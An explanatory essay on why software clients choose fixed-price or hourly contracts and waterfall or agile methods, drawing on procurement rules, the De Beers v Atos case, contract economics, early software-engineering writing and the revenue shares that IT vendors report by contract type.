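# Why software development moved from fixed-price waterfall contracts to time-and-materials and agile arrangements, and what that implies for AI coding agents

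## What do fixed price, time and materials, waterfall and agile mean?

In custom software development, one organisation, the vendor, builds software to fit the needs of another, the client. Before the work starts, they sign a contract that sets, among other things, how the client will pay. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor delivers an agreed scope for an agreed sum, whatever the work costs. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays an agreed rate for the hours worked, plus expenses.

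The parties also have to choose an order for the work. In waterfall development, the team settles the requirements before it designs anything and finishes the design before it writes code. In agile development, which began as an alternative to waterfall, the team works in short rounds called iterations or sprints. Each round usually lasts one to four weeks and ends in working software, and the requirements change based on what the last round produced.

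Software development changed in two ways, in how clients pay and in how teams work. A client can make either change without the other, though accounts of the software business often describe them as a single move from fixed-price waterfall to agile work by the hour. The specification links the two changes. It states, before work starts, what the software must do. A good specification is hard to write, and it is still hard to write when a company hands programming to a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to complete a task.

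### What the client pays for

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US federal purchasing, defines the payment terms precisely. Under its *Subpart 16.2*, the price in a firm-fixed-price contract does not change with the contractor's costs. The contractor bears any loss in full and keeps any savings, which gives it the strongest possible incentive to work efficiently. This type of contract suits purchases for which the agency has "reasonably definite" specifications and can establish a fair price at the outset.

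Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays an hourly rate that includes wages, overhead and profit, so the vendor earns a margin on every hour, including hours that a better team would not have needed. FAR's *16.601 Time-and-materials contracts* states that this gives the contractor "no positive profit incentive" to control costs, and therefore requires officials to monitor the work. Officials may use the contract only when nobody can estimate the extent or cost of the job with reasonable confidence, and only after recording a finding that no other type is suitable. They must also set a ceiling price, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk. A contract with such a ceiling is called capped time and materials, one of several mixed forms. These restrictions do not apply to private clients.

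An overrun, the work or cost beyond the original estimate, falls on the vendor under a fixed price and on the client under time and materials. Gopal and Koka start from this division in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, their study of 105 projects by an Indian software vendor. They also point out that a vendor under strict cost control can save money by skimping on quality. A fixed price protects the client's budget but may therefore leave the client with worse software.

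### What order the work goes in

In *De Beers UK Ltd v Atos Origin It Services UK Ltd*, a lawsuit over a failed software project, the English High Court judge Edwards-Stuart (2010) defined three development methods, largely using the two sides' glossaries. He described waterfall as the classical method, in which the parties expect to set out all requirements in detail before any development begins. Agile starts from a less formal description of what the client wants and relies on a high level of interaction between supplier and customer. Between the two is an "iterative" method, in which the team documents some requirements at the start, then builds in cycles and collects the client's feedback on each.

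Most people now count the iterative method as part of agile. The UK government's *Contracting For Agile Guidance Note* treats agile as an umbrella term for several models, all of which carry out the traditional project phases at the same time, in a series of cycles. An agile team might analyse, design, code and test a small part of the system in each cycle, whereas a waterfall team would go through each phase once. None of these definitions covers how the supplier is paid.

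### Why fixed price and waterfall go together, and why they need not

A vendor needs a written scope before it can set a price for it. If several vendors are bidding, they all need the same document so that the client can compare their bids. *Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement* (Shi and Susarla, 2009) describes fixed-price and cost-based contracts in outsourced information technology. The parties to a fixed-price contract write a detailed specification and settle the price when they sign. If the client later wants something else, it has to write a new specification for that part and negotiate a price for the amendment. Work on a cost basis can begin without a detailed specification, and the client can request a change without first negotiating the price.

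A fixed price requires written requirements before anyone starts to build, and waterfall produces them at that stage. Agile teams plan to revise the requirements every few weeks. If the price covered a complete list of features, each revision could mean renegotiating the price.

An agile contract can still have a fixed price if the price covers something smaller than the whole system. TechFAR Hub's *Contract Design*, guidance from the US Digital Service for federal buyers, has a sample contract for 15 sprints at a set price per sprint. Each sprint is three weeks of analysis, design, development and testing that ends in releasable code. The client knows the price and the number of sprints in advance, and chooses the features as the work proceeds. According to the guidance, agencies have bought agile development at a fixed price for an enterprise collaboration system, among other things, and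 by the hour for a complex electronic medical record system. It advises against a fixed price when the requirements are too uncertain to estimate, because the vendor may pad its bid with contingencies.

A fixed price per sprint commits the vendor to less than a fixed price for a finished system. The vendor owes competent work and tested code each sprint, but not a complete product after the fifteenth sprint, so it carries much less of the risk that the product will prove bigger than expected. A contractor owes even less under a "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contract, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) allows for small research jobs that the agency can describe only in general terms. The contractor earns a fixed sum for a stated amount of effort, whatever the results.

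The opposite combination, waterfall paid by the hour, needs no special contract terms. A client with a finished specification can hire programmers at an hourly rate to implement it. Construction is a close parallel. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) studied building contracts in Northern California, where the buyer typically hires an architect to design the building and then a contractor to build it. This is the waterfall sequence, but many of these buyers do not pay a fixed price. Cost-plus contracts, under which the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, are one of the two most common forms. Between 1995 and 2000, private buyers awarded 44 percent of non-residential projects by negotiation, which usually goes with cost-plus, and 18 percent by open competitive bidding.

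### A job that runs over

Suppose a vendor estimates that a job will take 1,000 hours. Each hour costs the vendor $60 in wages and overhead, and the vendor charges $80, so a client who pays by the hour should expect a bill of $80,000. The vendor bids $90,000 to do the same job for a fixed price. The extra $10,000 is in effect an insurance premium that the client pays to avoid the risk that the estimate is too low. If the job takes fewer than 1,125 hours, the client would have paid less by the hour.

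The job takes 1,500 hours. The vendor's cost rises from $60,000 to $90,000, and the contract decides who feels it.

| Contract and outcome | Client pays | Vendor's cost | Vendor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, 1,000 hours | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Fixed price, 1,000 hours | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| By the hour, 1,500 hours | $120,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Fixed price, 1,500 hours | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
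| Fixed price, 1,500 hours, of which 300 count as a change at $100 an hour | $120,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |

When the vendor bills by the hour, it earns $10,000 more from the late job than from the one finished on time. It loses $20 of margin for each hour it saves, unless another client is waiting for the same programmers. Under a fixed price, it gains $60 for each hour it saves. The federal rules describe this difference in incentives.

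In the last row of the table, the vendor argues that 300 of the 500 extra hours went into things the specification never mentioned, and it bills them through a change order, a paid amendment to the scope of a signed contract. If the argument succeeds, the fixed-price client pays the same as the hourly client, and the vendor earns the same. The fixed-price client has also had a dispute over what the specification means, and the table leaves out the management time, delay and legal fees that the dispute adds.

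The vendor charges $100 an hour for changes, above its ordinary rate of $80, because the client cannot easily take a change elsewhere once a project is under way. A new vendor would first have to learn the system. Shi and Susarla model the price of a change as the midpoint between the incumbent's cost and an outsider's. Here the 300 hours cost the incumbent $18,000. If the same change would cost an outsider $42,000, the midpoint is $30,000, or $100 an hour. Shi and Susarla note that the incumbent can raise that price by making the system opaque or by building it on proprietary technology that rivals do not use, which strengthens its bargaining position without improving the software.

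The lawsuit that Edwards-Stuart decided was a dispute of this kind. De Beers was moving part of its operations to Botswana and wanted a system to track rough diamonds, which its experts sort into more than 16,000 categories. The vendor, Atos, studied the business from the end of June to October 2007 so that it would be better placed to commit to a fixed price, and signed the contract in November. In March 2008 Atos told De Beers that it would miss the June deadline, probably by more than three months. By May its managers were alarmed by the cost overruns. Atos claimed that month that the scope had grown very significantly, and threatened to stop work unless De Beers renegotiated the contract. De Beers refused to negotiate on those terms, and Atos suspended work in early June and never resumed it.

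Both sides accepted that "splitting", the step that divides the blended stones into groups for sale, was outside the original scope and was added through a change request. The harder cases were requirements that had been in the contract from the start but proved far more complicated than Atos had understood. The law firm commentary Fieldfisher's *De Beers v Atos Origin* reports Atos's argument that, in certain instances, the need for a more complex solution was itself a change that entitled it to more money. Before ruling on that, the court had to determine the baseline, meaning what the parties had originally agreed.

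The court ruled against Atos on the central issue. Clifford Chance's *Dos and Don'ts when an IT Project is in difficulties* (2011) explains that Atos had no right to demand a new price for "scope creep" and suspend work when De Beers refused. Doing so was a repudiatory breach, meaning one serious enough to let De Beers end the contract. De Beers received £1.4 million, a figure that allowed for the unpaid part of the price and for increases in scope. Pinsent Masons' *De Beers v Atos* identifies Atos's failure to understand the client's business as the core of the dispute, made worse by a rigid fixed price and a change process that could not cope as the scope evolved. Courts hear only the disputes that the parties fail to settle, so the case is no guide to how often this happens, but it shows that months of paid analysis before signing may not be enough to make a specification safe to price.

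### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what the parties should do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts for complex work are incomplete, because identifying every contingency in advance would cost too much. Gopal and Koka argue that this is true of both fixed price and time and materials contracts for software. Shi and Susarla give reasons particular to information technology. The client's business and the technology change during the project, and each system is so specific to its firm that nobody can list everything the vendor should deliver. They also point out that in a dispute, the client and the vendor may both know which of them caused an extra cost, but a court may be unable to verify it.

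Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, built the standard model of how a buyer should choose a contract in this situation. A fixed price gives the seller a reason to keep costs down, and cost-plus does not. But if the design turns out to have a gap, the parties to a fixed-price contract must haggle over a new price, which destroys part of the project's value. In a simplified version from the later paper by Bajari and colleagues, τ is the probability that the design covers whatever happens, c₀ and c₁ are the costs of the work under fixed price and cost-plus, and v₀ and v₁ are what the project is worth to the buyer under each once a gap has appeared. For a given design, a fixed price is better when the saving exceeds the chance of a gap multiplied by the loss from haggling, or c₁ − c₀ > (1 − τ)(v₁ − v₀). If a fixed price would save $10,000 and haggling would destroy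 $30,000, the buyer should choose the fixed price as long as the chance of a gap is below one in three. A more complex project costs more to describe fully, so it is rational for the buyer to leave more gaps in the design, which makes cost-plus more attractive.

Highway paving provides one good measurement of the loss from renegotiation. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that the costs of adapting paving contracts after signing were 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. That percentage can't be applied directly to software, but it is large for work as familiar as paving.

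The model also makes time and materials look slightly better for the client than it is. Software researchers commonly treat hourly contracts as a kind of cost-plus, and both let the client change course without renegotiating the total. Under cost-plus with a stipulated fee, however, the vendor's profit doesn't depend on how long the work takes. With a fee of $20,000, the vendor in the example would still earn $20,000 after 1,500 hours, and the client would pay $110,000. Under an hourly contract, the vendor would earn $30,000 and the client would pay $120,000, so the client has more reason to monitor the hours than cost-plus theory suggests.

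## Why is it hard to say in advance what software should do?

A fixed price works well for both sides when the specification covers nearly everything that will come up. If clients could get such a specification by spending more on analysis, they could buy most software the way they buy machinery. Engineers were already arguing about whether this was possible in the 1970s. *Getting the Requirements Right* (1977), an issue of the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, blamed late and disappointing systems mainly on inaccurate or incomplete requirements. The remedy for that is more work before coding starts. Other engineers came to think that no amount of work would produce a complete specification before anyone had built anything.

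### From Royce to the Agile Manifesto

People usually trace the waterfall sequence to *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, a 1970 conference paper by Winston Royce, who had spent about nine years on software for spacecraft missions. Royce drew a chain of seven steps: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. He believed in the order, but wrote that following it in this simple form "is risky and invites failure."

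Royce's reason was technical. The team learns how fast the program runs and how much storage it uses only during testing, near the end of the project. If the program fails to meet a limit, a small patch won't fix it, and the team has to redesign the program or change the requirements. Royce thought the schedule or the cost could then overrun by as much as 100 percent. He therefore added five steps: a preliminary design before the analysis, thorough documentation, a trial version, carefully planned testing and formal involvement of the customer. If the program was the first of its kind, he wanted the customer to receive the second version. A 30-month project might spend 10 months on the trial version.

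In *Iterative and Incremental Development*, a history of the alternatives to waterfall, Larman and Basili (2003) complain that many readers took Royce's paper as a model of the single pass he warned against. Royce did give that warning, but he was not an early advocate of agile. He called for "ruthless enforcement of documentation requirements" and estimated that a client buying $5 million of software needed a specification of about 1,500 pages, compared with 30 pages for $5 million of hardware. He also noticed, without explaining why, that what a design will do is "subject to wide interpretation even after previous agreement."

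Fifteen years later, the US military adopted a similar sequence for the software it bought. The Department of Defense's *Defense System Software Development*, a standard better known as DOD-STD-2167, took effect in June 1985 and set out six phases: requirements analysis, preliminary design, detailed design, coding with unit testing, integration, and a test of the finished item. The contractor had to define "a complete set" of requirements for each item and present them at a formal review. Once the agency approved them, they became a baseline that the contractor could change only with approval.

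The standard allowed more iteration than its reputation suggests. The opening of *Defense System Software Development* describes software development as "usually an iterative process", and later clauses allow phases to overlap and several versions to be in progress at once. Larman and Basili nevertheless describe it as requiring a strict single pass. They report that its principal author later regretted it and said he had not heard of iterative development at the time, which is hard to reconcile with those clauses. Their account of the 1988 revision better explains the reputation. The revision was meant to be neutral between methods, but many readers still saw a preference for waterfall because the milestones were documents. A contractor that must get a complete requirements document approved before moving on will probably work in sequence, even if other clauses permit iteration.

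Some military contractors were already working differently. From 1972, a division of IBM wrote the command and control software for the first US Trident submarine in four iterations of about six months each. The software ran to more than a million lines of code. The team still did a lot of specification at the start, and IBM faced a penalty of $100,000 for every day it was late. So a contract could set a strict deadline and still let the team build in iterations.

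The Pentagon replaced the standard in December 1994 with one that let requirements develop from one build to the next. In February 2001, 17 advocates of lighter methods met in Utah and produced the Agile Manifesto. It ranks customer collaboration above contract negotiation, responding to change above following a plan, and working software above comprehensive documentation. The last of these is nearly the reverse of Royce's advice. The signatories wrote that they also valued the lower-ranked items, so they were not telling clients to do without contracts, and the manifesto doesn't cover how to pay for software. Ranking collaboration above contract negotiation makes sense if requirements change for good reasons, which software engineers had been describing for about twenty years.

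### Why specifications stay incomplete

The best-known critics of complete upfront requirements wrote in the 1980s and argued mostly from experience, with little data. The strength of each reason therefore depends on how well it fits the project.

First, clients learn what they want by using the software. Brooks (1986) took the strongest position, arguing in *No Silver Bullet* that a client, even one working with a software engineer, cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. Suppose a clinic asks for a booking screen that lists free appointments by doctor. On the first morning, the receptionists discover that most callers want the earliest appointment with any doctor. Nobody made a mistake in the requirements meeting. When each doctor had a paper diary, searching all of them took too long, so the receptionists never offered this option and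 callers never asked for it.

According to Larman and Basili, Daniel McCracken and Michael Jackson attacked the "stultifying waterfall" a few years before Brooks, arguing that users do not know all their requirements at the start and that their needs change during development. For a mass-market product, the client may have nobody to ask. Scenario Plus' *Do User Requirements Exist?* points out that a future model has no users, even though the existing product may have millions.

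Brooks recommended building a prototype, a rough version that performs the main functions, so that the client can try it. A prototype would have exposed the clinic's problem in an afternoon. But he noted that prototypes typically leave out the exceptions and don't handle invalid input. A client who approves a prototype has therefore approved only the ordinary cases, and the unusual cases, which often take most of the work, still have to be specified.

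Second, much of what people know about their work is tacit, meaning they use it but have never put it into words. David Parnas and Paul Clements gave this as a reason in 1986. In Larman and Basili's paraphrase, users seldom know exactly what they want and cannot articulate everything they know. A warehouse supervisor might tell an analyst that orders go out in the order they arrive. But she holds one customer's orders until Thursday, because that customer has nobody to unload a truck before then. She has done this for years and doesn't think of it as a rule. The new program sends the orders out in sequence, as specified, and that customer's orders come back undelivered.

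Extra work before signing a contract helps uncover tacit knowledge, but only to a point. An analyst who spends a week in the warehouse may notice the Thursday orders. Yet Atos spent months studying how De Beers handled its diamonds and still underestimated requirements that were in the contract from the start. In the 1980s, Bill Curtis and colleagues did a field study of 19 large software projects and concluded that development is at least partly a process of learning and communication.

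Third, existing systems contain constraints that nobody remembers. New software has to exchange data with older programs and fit the procedures of the organisations around it. Brooks called much of the resulting complexity arbitrary, because the connections between computer systems don't follow general laws of the kind physicists expect to find. They differ only because different people designed them. Imagine a billing program that must send invoices to a 20-year-old accounting system. The specification's only line on this is "send each invoice to accounts". The old system cuts invoice numbers off after eight digits, but the programmer who chose that limit retired long ago, so the team finds out when two invoices end up with the same number.

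Somebody could discover the eight-digit limit only by sending a long invoice number to the real system, not by thinking carefully about billing. A vendor usually gets access to that system only after signing the contract. Parnas and Clements made the broader point that many details become known only when implementation is well under way. Speed and storage, which worried Royce, are details of this kind.

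Fourth, the world changes while the team is working. In January, a retailer signs off a specification for till software with one rate of sales tax. In June, the government sets a lower rate for children's clothes. Better analysis would not have helped, because the specification was correct when both sides signed it. A shorter project would have left less time for the law to change. Brooks listed changes in users, laws and computers among the things that force software to change. He added that success also leads to changes, because people who like a program start using it for things its designers didn't intend.

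Even NASA could not settle the requirements for the Space Shuttle's main flight software in advance. According to Larman and Basili, an IBM team built the software between 1977 and 1980 in 17 iterations over 31 months, because the requirements kept changing during development. In their own account, the engineers sound almost apologetic about departing from the "ideal" sequence.

Finally, a specification that leaves nothing open is close to being the program. For example, the sentence "customers may return goods within 30 days for a refund" leaves open whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, and whether the shop refunds the postage. A customer who bought three items at a discount for buying three, and returns one, might get back a third of the price, or less. If the sentence leaves ten independent yes-or-no questions open, it fits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different programs. The author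 of the specification can settle all ten, but only by making the decisions a programmer would otherwise make and writing them down just as precisely. By then, the author has done most of the thinking that goes into the program, but nobody has run any code to see whether the decisions work together.

William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in 1982 that specification and design necessarily influence each other. Larman and Basili count this among the early arguments for building software in rounds. Brooks thought that the hard part of programming was deciding what to say, and that much of the work of building a program was "the debugging of the specification." If he was right, making the decisions in a document before coding begins only moves that work to a stage when the team cannot test its answers.

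Brooks also explained why a client has trouble checking such a document. An architect's client can see from a floor plan that the kitchen has no door. Software has no natural shape in space, so diagramming it takes several overlapping networks, such as the flow of data and the order of events, and no single drawing shows the whole. This is one reason the comparison with construction is limited.

Brooks thought that many of the problems in buying software came from buyers' assumption that they could specify a satisfactory system in advance, collect bids, have it built and install it. He called this assumption "fundamentally wrong". He makes a good case that complete specifications are out of reach for most new systems. A fixed price can still work with an incomplete one, but in the model from Bajari and Tadelis, the gaps must be rare enough or cheap enough to settle. The specification for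 a small website may leave a hundred details open without causing a dispute, because the client would accept any sensible answer. Gaps are dangerous when the vendor could reasonably make a choice that the client could reasonably reject.

### How much requirements change, and what a late change costs

Larman and Basili quote a 1999 review that gives at least some indication of how often specifications missed what users needed. In a $37 billion sample of US defence projects, three quarters of the projects failed or were never used, and only 2 percent of the sample was used without extensive modification.

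The review's figures support the claim that specifications often fail, but not any particular estimate of how much they change. The figures do not separate software that met an outdated requirement from software that was simply bad, and large defence projects are not typical of what businesses buy. Calculating a rate of change would require counting the requirements at signing and those the client added, altered or dropped before delivery, which can't be done from the review's figures.

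How much this matters depends on how much late changes cost. Barry Boehm, chief scientist at TRW, the defence contractor where Royce also worked, gave the standard answer in 1976 and developed it in a 1981 book. He reported that an error in the requirements costs far more to fix the longer it stays in the system. One of his charts shows the cost rising about 40-fold between the requirements phase and acceptance testing, the client's check before it accepts the software. Another shows a rise of about 100-fold for large projects before delivery. The usual explanation is that changing one sentence in a specification can require changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user instructions.

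If a $100 correction really grows to $4,000 by the time of acceptance, a client should invest heavily in getting the requirements right at the start. Kent Beck, who developed the agile method Extreme Programming, rejected that premise. In *Extreme Programming Explained*, he argued that a team can keep the cost of corrections nearly flat if it keeps the design simple, runs automated tests all the time and tidies the code as it goes. If the cost stays flat, it is better to put off decisions until the client knows more. The two sides could therefore give opposite advice even if they agreed on how little clients know at the start.

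Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the evidence for Boehm's curve and then tested it on new data. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or his related work. They found nine sources based on real projects, including the original ones from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, but could no longer obtain most of the underlying data. A later NASA paper listed nine earlier "studies" of what errors cost, but only Boehm's book used real project data. The others included invented examples and an exercise on paper. The NASA paper also had figures from five projects of its own, which did match the steep curve.

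The belief is still popular. Menzies and colleagues surveyed software engineers about 11 supposed laws of their field. Practitioners agreed most strongly with the claim that requirements errors cost the most to fix once the software is in production. Only 16 practitioners rated that claim, so the survey is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

The researchers tested this on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers recorded their working time in minutes and noted the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers then calculated the average time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects the team removed in it. The results for defects that arose in the requirements phase were as follows.

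| Where the team removed the error | Median minutes | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

Median fix times rise somewhat in the last two stages, but individual times vary so much that most differences between stages were not statistically significant. Design errors took a median of 11 minutes to fix in design review and 14 in acceptance testing. The only significant increase was for errors made during planning, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. No increase of 40 or 100 times appeared, even among the slowest fixes.

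This is good evidence against a universal law, but much weaker evidence that late changes take little effort. The projects were small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and Boehm himself had published a flatter curve for small projects in 1980. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may survive in very large systems, and they had too few projects of any one kind to check. All the teams also used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning, reviews and a trained coach, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The teams removed 44 percent of their defects before coding, so they were already doing the early checking that Boehm's curve supports. The data therefore cannot show what would have happened to teams that skipped it.

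For contracts, the biggest limitation is that the researchers counted only defects, meaning corrections that make the product right. About a quarter of these were simple documentation fixes. When the clinic's receptionists ask for a search across all doctors, they are asking for a different product, so the count would leave out their request. The data also stop before delivery, and too few requirements errors lasted until acceptance testing for the researchers to report a figure. Acceptance testing is often when a client under a waterfall contract first sees the working system.

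Beck's flat curve has little firm evidence behind it either. Menzies and colleagues cite an anecdotal report on a three-year, 50-person Extreme Programming project where rework became increasingly expensive as the system grew to 500,000 lines. They also cite a million-line missile defence system on which the cost of late changes rose only slowly. Boehm attributed this to the team having dealt early with the risks in the system's basic structure. These cases suggest that the curve depends on the system's size and how well its structure absorbs change, and that a good team can influence it.

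Even if the curve is flat, a client with a fixed-price contract might pay a lot for a late change, because the curve describes the vendor's effort rather than the price the vendor charges. In the earlier example, the vendor charged $100 for an hour that cost it $60.

### Software that can be specified closely

Some kinds of software can realistically be specified in detail. A communication protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data between computers. Its standard has to define the format of every message so that teams that have never met can write programs that work together. A compiler translates a programming language into instructions for a machine, and for an established language, a published definition states what each valid program should do. A port moves an existing program to a new machine or language. The team can settle almost any question about what the new version should do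 by running both versions on the same input and comparing the results. In regulated fields, the law may supply the rule, as with a tax calculation.

Such software can still be hard to write. Royce described whole departments working on the mathematics of orbits, which was easy to specify but hard to do. Their work ended up as a few lines of arithmetic in the program, and if they made a mistake, a small change to the code corrected it. Speed and storage involved simpler ideas, but no equation predicted them, and a mistake there could force the team to start again.

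In all these examples, somebody has settled what counts as correct before the project starts. The team can check its work against that answer without asking the client, and the answer is unlikely to change before delivery. A clinic's booking system is different because its correct behaviour is whatever suits the receptionists and patients. Only they can judge it, and their view changes once they start using the system. The Department of Defense recognised part of this distinction when it allowed all or part of its 1985 standard to be waived for small programs with a fixed function that nobody expected to change. The full procedure, with its complete set of requirements, was for software whose requirements were harder to pin down.

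The type of software is only a rough guide to how well its requirements can be known in advance. Larman and Basili describe a compiler project from the 1970s that took 17 iterations over 20 months, and the team used feedback to revise the requirements for the language. The languages were new and served particular applications, so the team had no settled definition to work from. The shuttle software's requirements also kept changing, even though it had to meet very high safety standards. A regulator can make a vendor write down its requirements and test against them, but the requirements may still be wrong.

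Ports have a similar weakness. Brooks thought that even a client who makes the simplest request, for a new system that works like the old manual one, never wants exactly that. The same is often true when the old system is a program. The client will want some of its faults fixed, but other programs may depend on some of those faults. Each improvement is a new requirement that the old program doesn't help specify.

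A team can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but Brooks pointed out that even a perfect proof does not show that the specification is right. If the specification requires orders to ship in sequence and the customer can only unload on Thursdays, the proven program will still send trucks on Monday.

A large system usually contains parts of both kinds. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, where the military settles the basic design in detail because early mistakes may be too expensive to undo. Developers can build smaller pieces of software, such as lift controls and radar displays, in short rounds as long as the connections between them are well defined. A client could pay for the two kinds of work differently.

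A client can also avoid most of the specification by buying a finished product and adapting its own procedures to it. In Brooks' account, a company that bought a $2 million computer in 1960 felt it could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted its procedures. By the 1980s, an office computer cost $50,000, and its buyer took a standard payroll package and changed its procedures to suit. These packages were not much more flexible than the ones buyers had turned down in the 1950s and 1960s. But a buyer could ask an existing customer how well a package worked, and did not have to describe a program that nobody had written.

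## Did software contracts in fact move to time and materials?

Several large vendors publish their revenue by contract type, and at the big Indian ones, fixed-price work gained share while agile was spreading. Many accounts of the software business assume instead that clients moved away from fixed prices at about the time agile replaced waterfall. We would also expect that move if most specifications for new software have gaps.

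### Fixed price gained ground at the large vendors

India's IT services companies, which build and maintain software mostly for clients in North America and Europe, moved toward fixed-price contracts. Nasscom, their trade association, put fixed price at 38 percent of the industry's revenue in fiscal 2009. Hindu Business Line (2015) reported that the share had risen to 48 percent about five years later, while time and materials had fallen from 62 to 52 percent.

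Ganesh Natarajan, who then ran the vendor Zensar, told the newspaper that fixed price would reach 70 to 75 percent within two or three years. Infosys, India's second-largest IT services company, stayed well below that in the years cited here, though it was already increasing its proportion of fixed-price projects in fiscal 2002. Infosys' *Form 20-F* (2015), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, gives fixed-price shares of 40.0, 40.8 and 42.1 percent for fiscal 2013, 2014 and 2015. Infosys' *Form 20-F* (2025) gives 53 percent for fiscal 2024 and 54 percent for fiscal 2025. Both reports attribute the increase, in almost the same words, to client requirements and pressure on IT budgets.

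The older figures are shares of services revenue, which includes business process work, meaning routine operations such as payroll that the vendor runs for the client, while the newer ones are shares of all revenue, which also includes software products. According to Infosys's financial statements (2026), products and platforms brought in 4.7 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025. If all of that counted as fixed price, the fixed-price share of services revenue would be about 52 percent, and if none of it did, about 57 percent. Even allowing for the change of base, then, the share rose by between 10 and 15 points in ten years.

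Mint (2026), an Indian business newspaper, reported in May that the large vendors were winning more fixed-price and outcome-based work as AI tools spread. Its figures for Infosys give that claim little support, since the share of such work rose only from 53 percent in fiscal 2022 to 54 percent in fiscal 2025. Infosys reported 54 percent again for fiscal 2026, which Mint's comparison does not cover.

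Cognizant, a US-listed competitor, moved further toward fixed price. According to Mint, its fixed-price share of revenue rose from 43 percent at the end of 2022 to 47 percent at the end of 2025. Hourly revenue fell by 4 percent over the same period to $9.1 billion, or about 43 percent of the total. Roughly a tenth of Cognizant's revenue therefore came from neither type. Mint's figure of 46 percent for Infosys's hourly share may be too high, because it counts all revenue outside fixed price as hourly, and some Infosys clients pay per transaction.

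EPAM, a US-listed software engineering company, comes closest to the common account. Time and materials brought in 80 percent of its revenue in 2025, but that was down from 87 percent in 2023. Over the same two years, its fixed-price revenue rose from $579 million to $1.06 billion, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the company's growth.

| Whose revenue | Fixed-price share at the start | Fixed-price share at the end |
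|---|---|---|
| Indian IT services industry | 38% (fiscal 2009) | 48% (about five years later) |
| Infosys | 40% (fiscal 2013, services only) | 54% (fiscal 2026, all revenue) |
| Cognizant | 43% (2022) | 47% (2025) |
| EPAM | 12% (2023) | 19% (2025) |

The Indian outsourcing industry earned most of its revenue by the hour in fiscal 2009 and has moved towards fixed price since. These figures give no sign that hourly contracts replaced fixed-price ones there. The common account may still be right about small agencies, which seldom publish their accounts, or about other countries before 2009, and it is right that clients buy a great deal of software work by the hour.

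### What a share of revenue hides

A contract type's share of revenue can differ from its share of projects. Suppose a vendor has one fixed-price contract worth $50 million and 50 hourly contracts worth $1 million each. Fixed price accounts for half of its revenue but only one of its 51 contracts. If the large contract ends, the fixed-price share drops to zero, even though none of the other 50 clients has changed its type of contract.

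Much of the fixed-price revenue also has little to do with building new software. Infosys' annual report for fiscal 2025 attributes the 54 percent to "fixed-price, fixed-timeframe projects", but the company's financial statements attribute the same percentage to "fixed-price contracts", which include maintenance. Under most fixed-price contracts, Infosys can bill when it completes a milestone. It becomes entitled to the money for fixed-price maintenance as time passes, and it accounts for that money in the same way as unbilled hourly work.

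A client who pays $100,000 a month for maintenance is buying something like a subscription. The vendor takes the risk that the system will break more often than expected, but it can estimate that risk from last year's fault reports and doesn't need a specification of an unbuilt system. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst, told Hindu Business Line in 2015 that many fixed-price contracts were really managed services, in which the vendor takes over running a system or function. If this kind of work grew faster than new development, the fixed-price share would rise even if clients bought new software as before.

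"Fixed price" can also mean a fixed team for a fixed period. A vendor could reasonably record revenue as fixed price under a contract like the US Digital Service's sample, which sets a price per sprint. Yet a client could switch from an hourly contract to one like this without writing any additional requirements.

Finally, the figures leave out software that companies write with their own employees, because that work involves no contract with a vendor. If a vendor earns $50 million each from fixed-price and hourly contracts, and its clients take $10 million of the hourly work in-house, the fixed-price share rises from 50 to 56 percent even though no client has become more willing to agree to a fixed price.

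These gaps weaken any claim that clients now buy more new software at a fixed price. They do less to support the claim that the industry moved to time and materials, which would require hourly contracts to have gained share in new development while losing it overall. That is possible, but the published shares give no reason to believe it.

### Agile spread without a matching change in payment

Agile has clearly spread since the 2001 manifesto, and even the US government now publishes guidance on buying sprints. The share of paid software work that is agile is much harder to measure, because companies don't have to report how their teams work. Accounting rules do require them to break down their revenue in ways that reflect its timing and risk, and the type of contract affects both.

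Surveys of development methods measure shares of people or teams, whereas the contract shares are shares of money. Survey results also depend on who replies and what they call agile. A team that writes all its requirements in January and then codes in two-week sprints until June might or might not describe itself as agile. Subtracting one percentage from the other therefore doesn't give the share of agile work done at a fixed price.

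When fixed-price contracts bring in 54 percent of a vendor's revenue, agile work can bring in at most 46 percent unless some of it is also fixed-price. If, hypothetically, agile teams brought in 70 percent, at least 24 percent of revenue would have to come from fixed-price agile work. The distinction between agile and waterfall may not mean much for maintenance. But anyone who believes both that agile has become the normal way to work and that it requires hourly payment has to explain where the fixed-price revenue comes from.

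Infosys shows how a vendor made fixed prices work in the early days. In fiscal 2002, it often sold development projects with a fixed price and deadline. It typically sent two to five people to the client's offices to determine the scope and requirements. Once they had an initial specification, the project managers went back to India to supervise a team of 10 to 50, and a few people stayed with the client to handle changes in scope. Infosys also tried to get the client to approve the specification, design documents and acceptance test scripts early.

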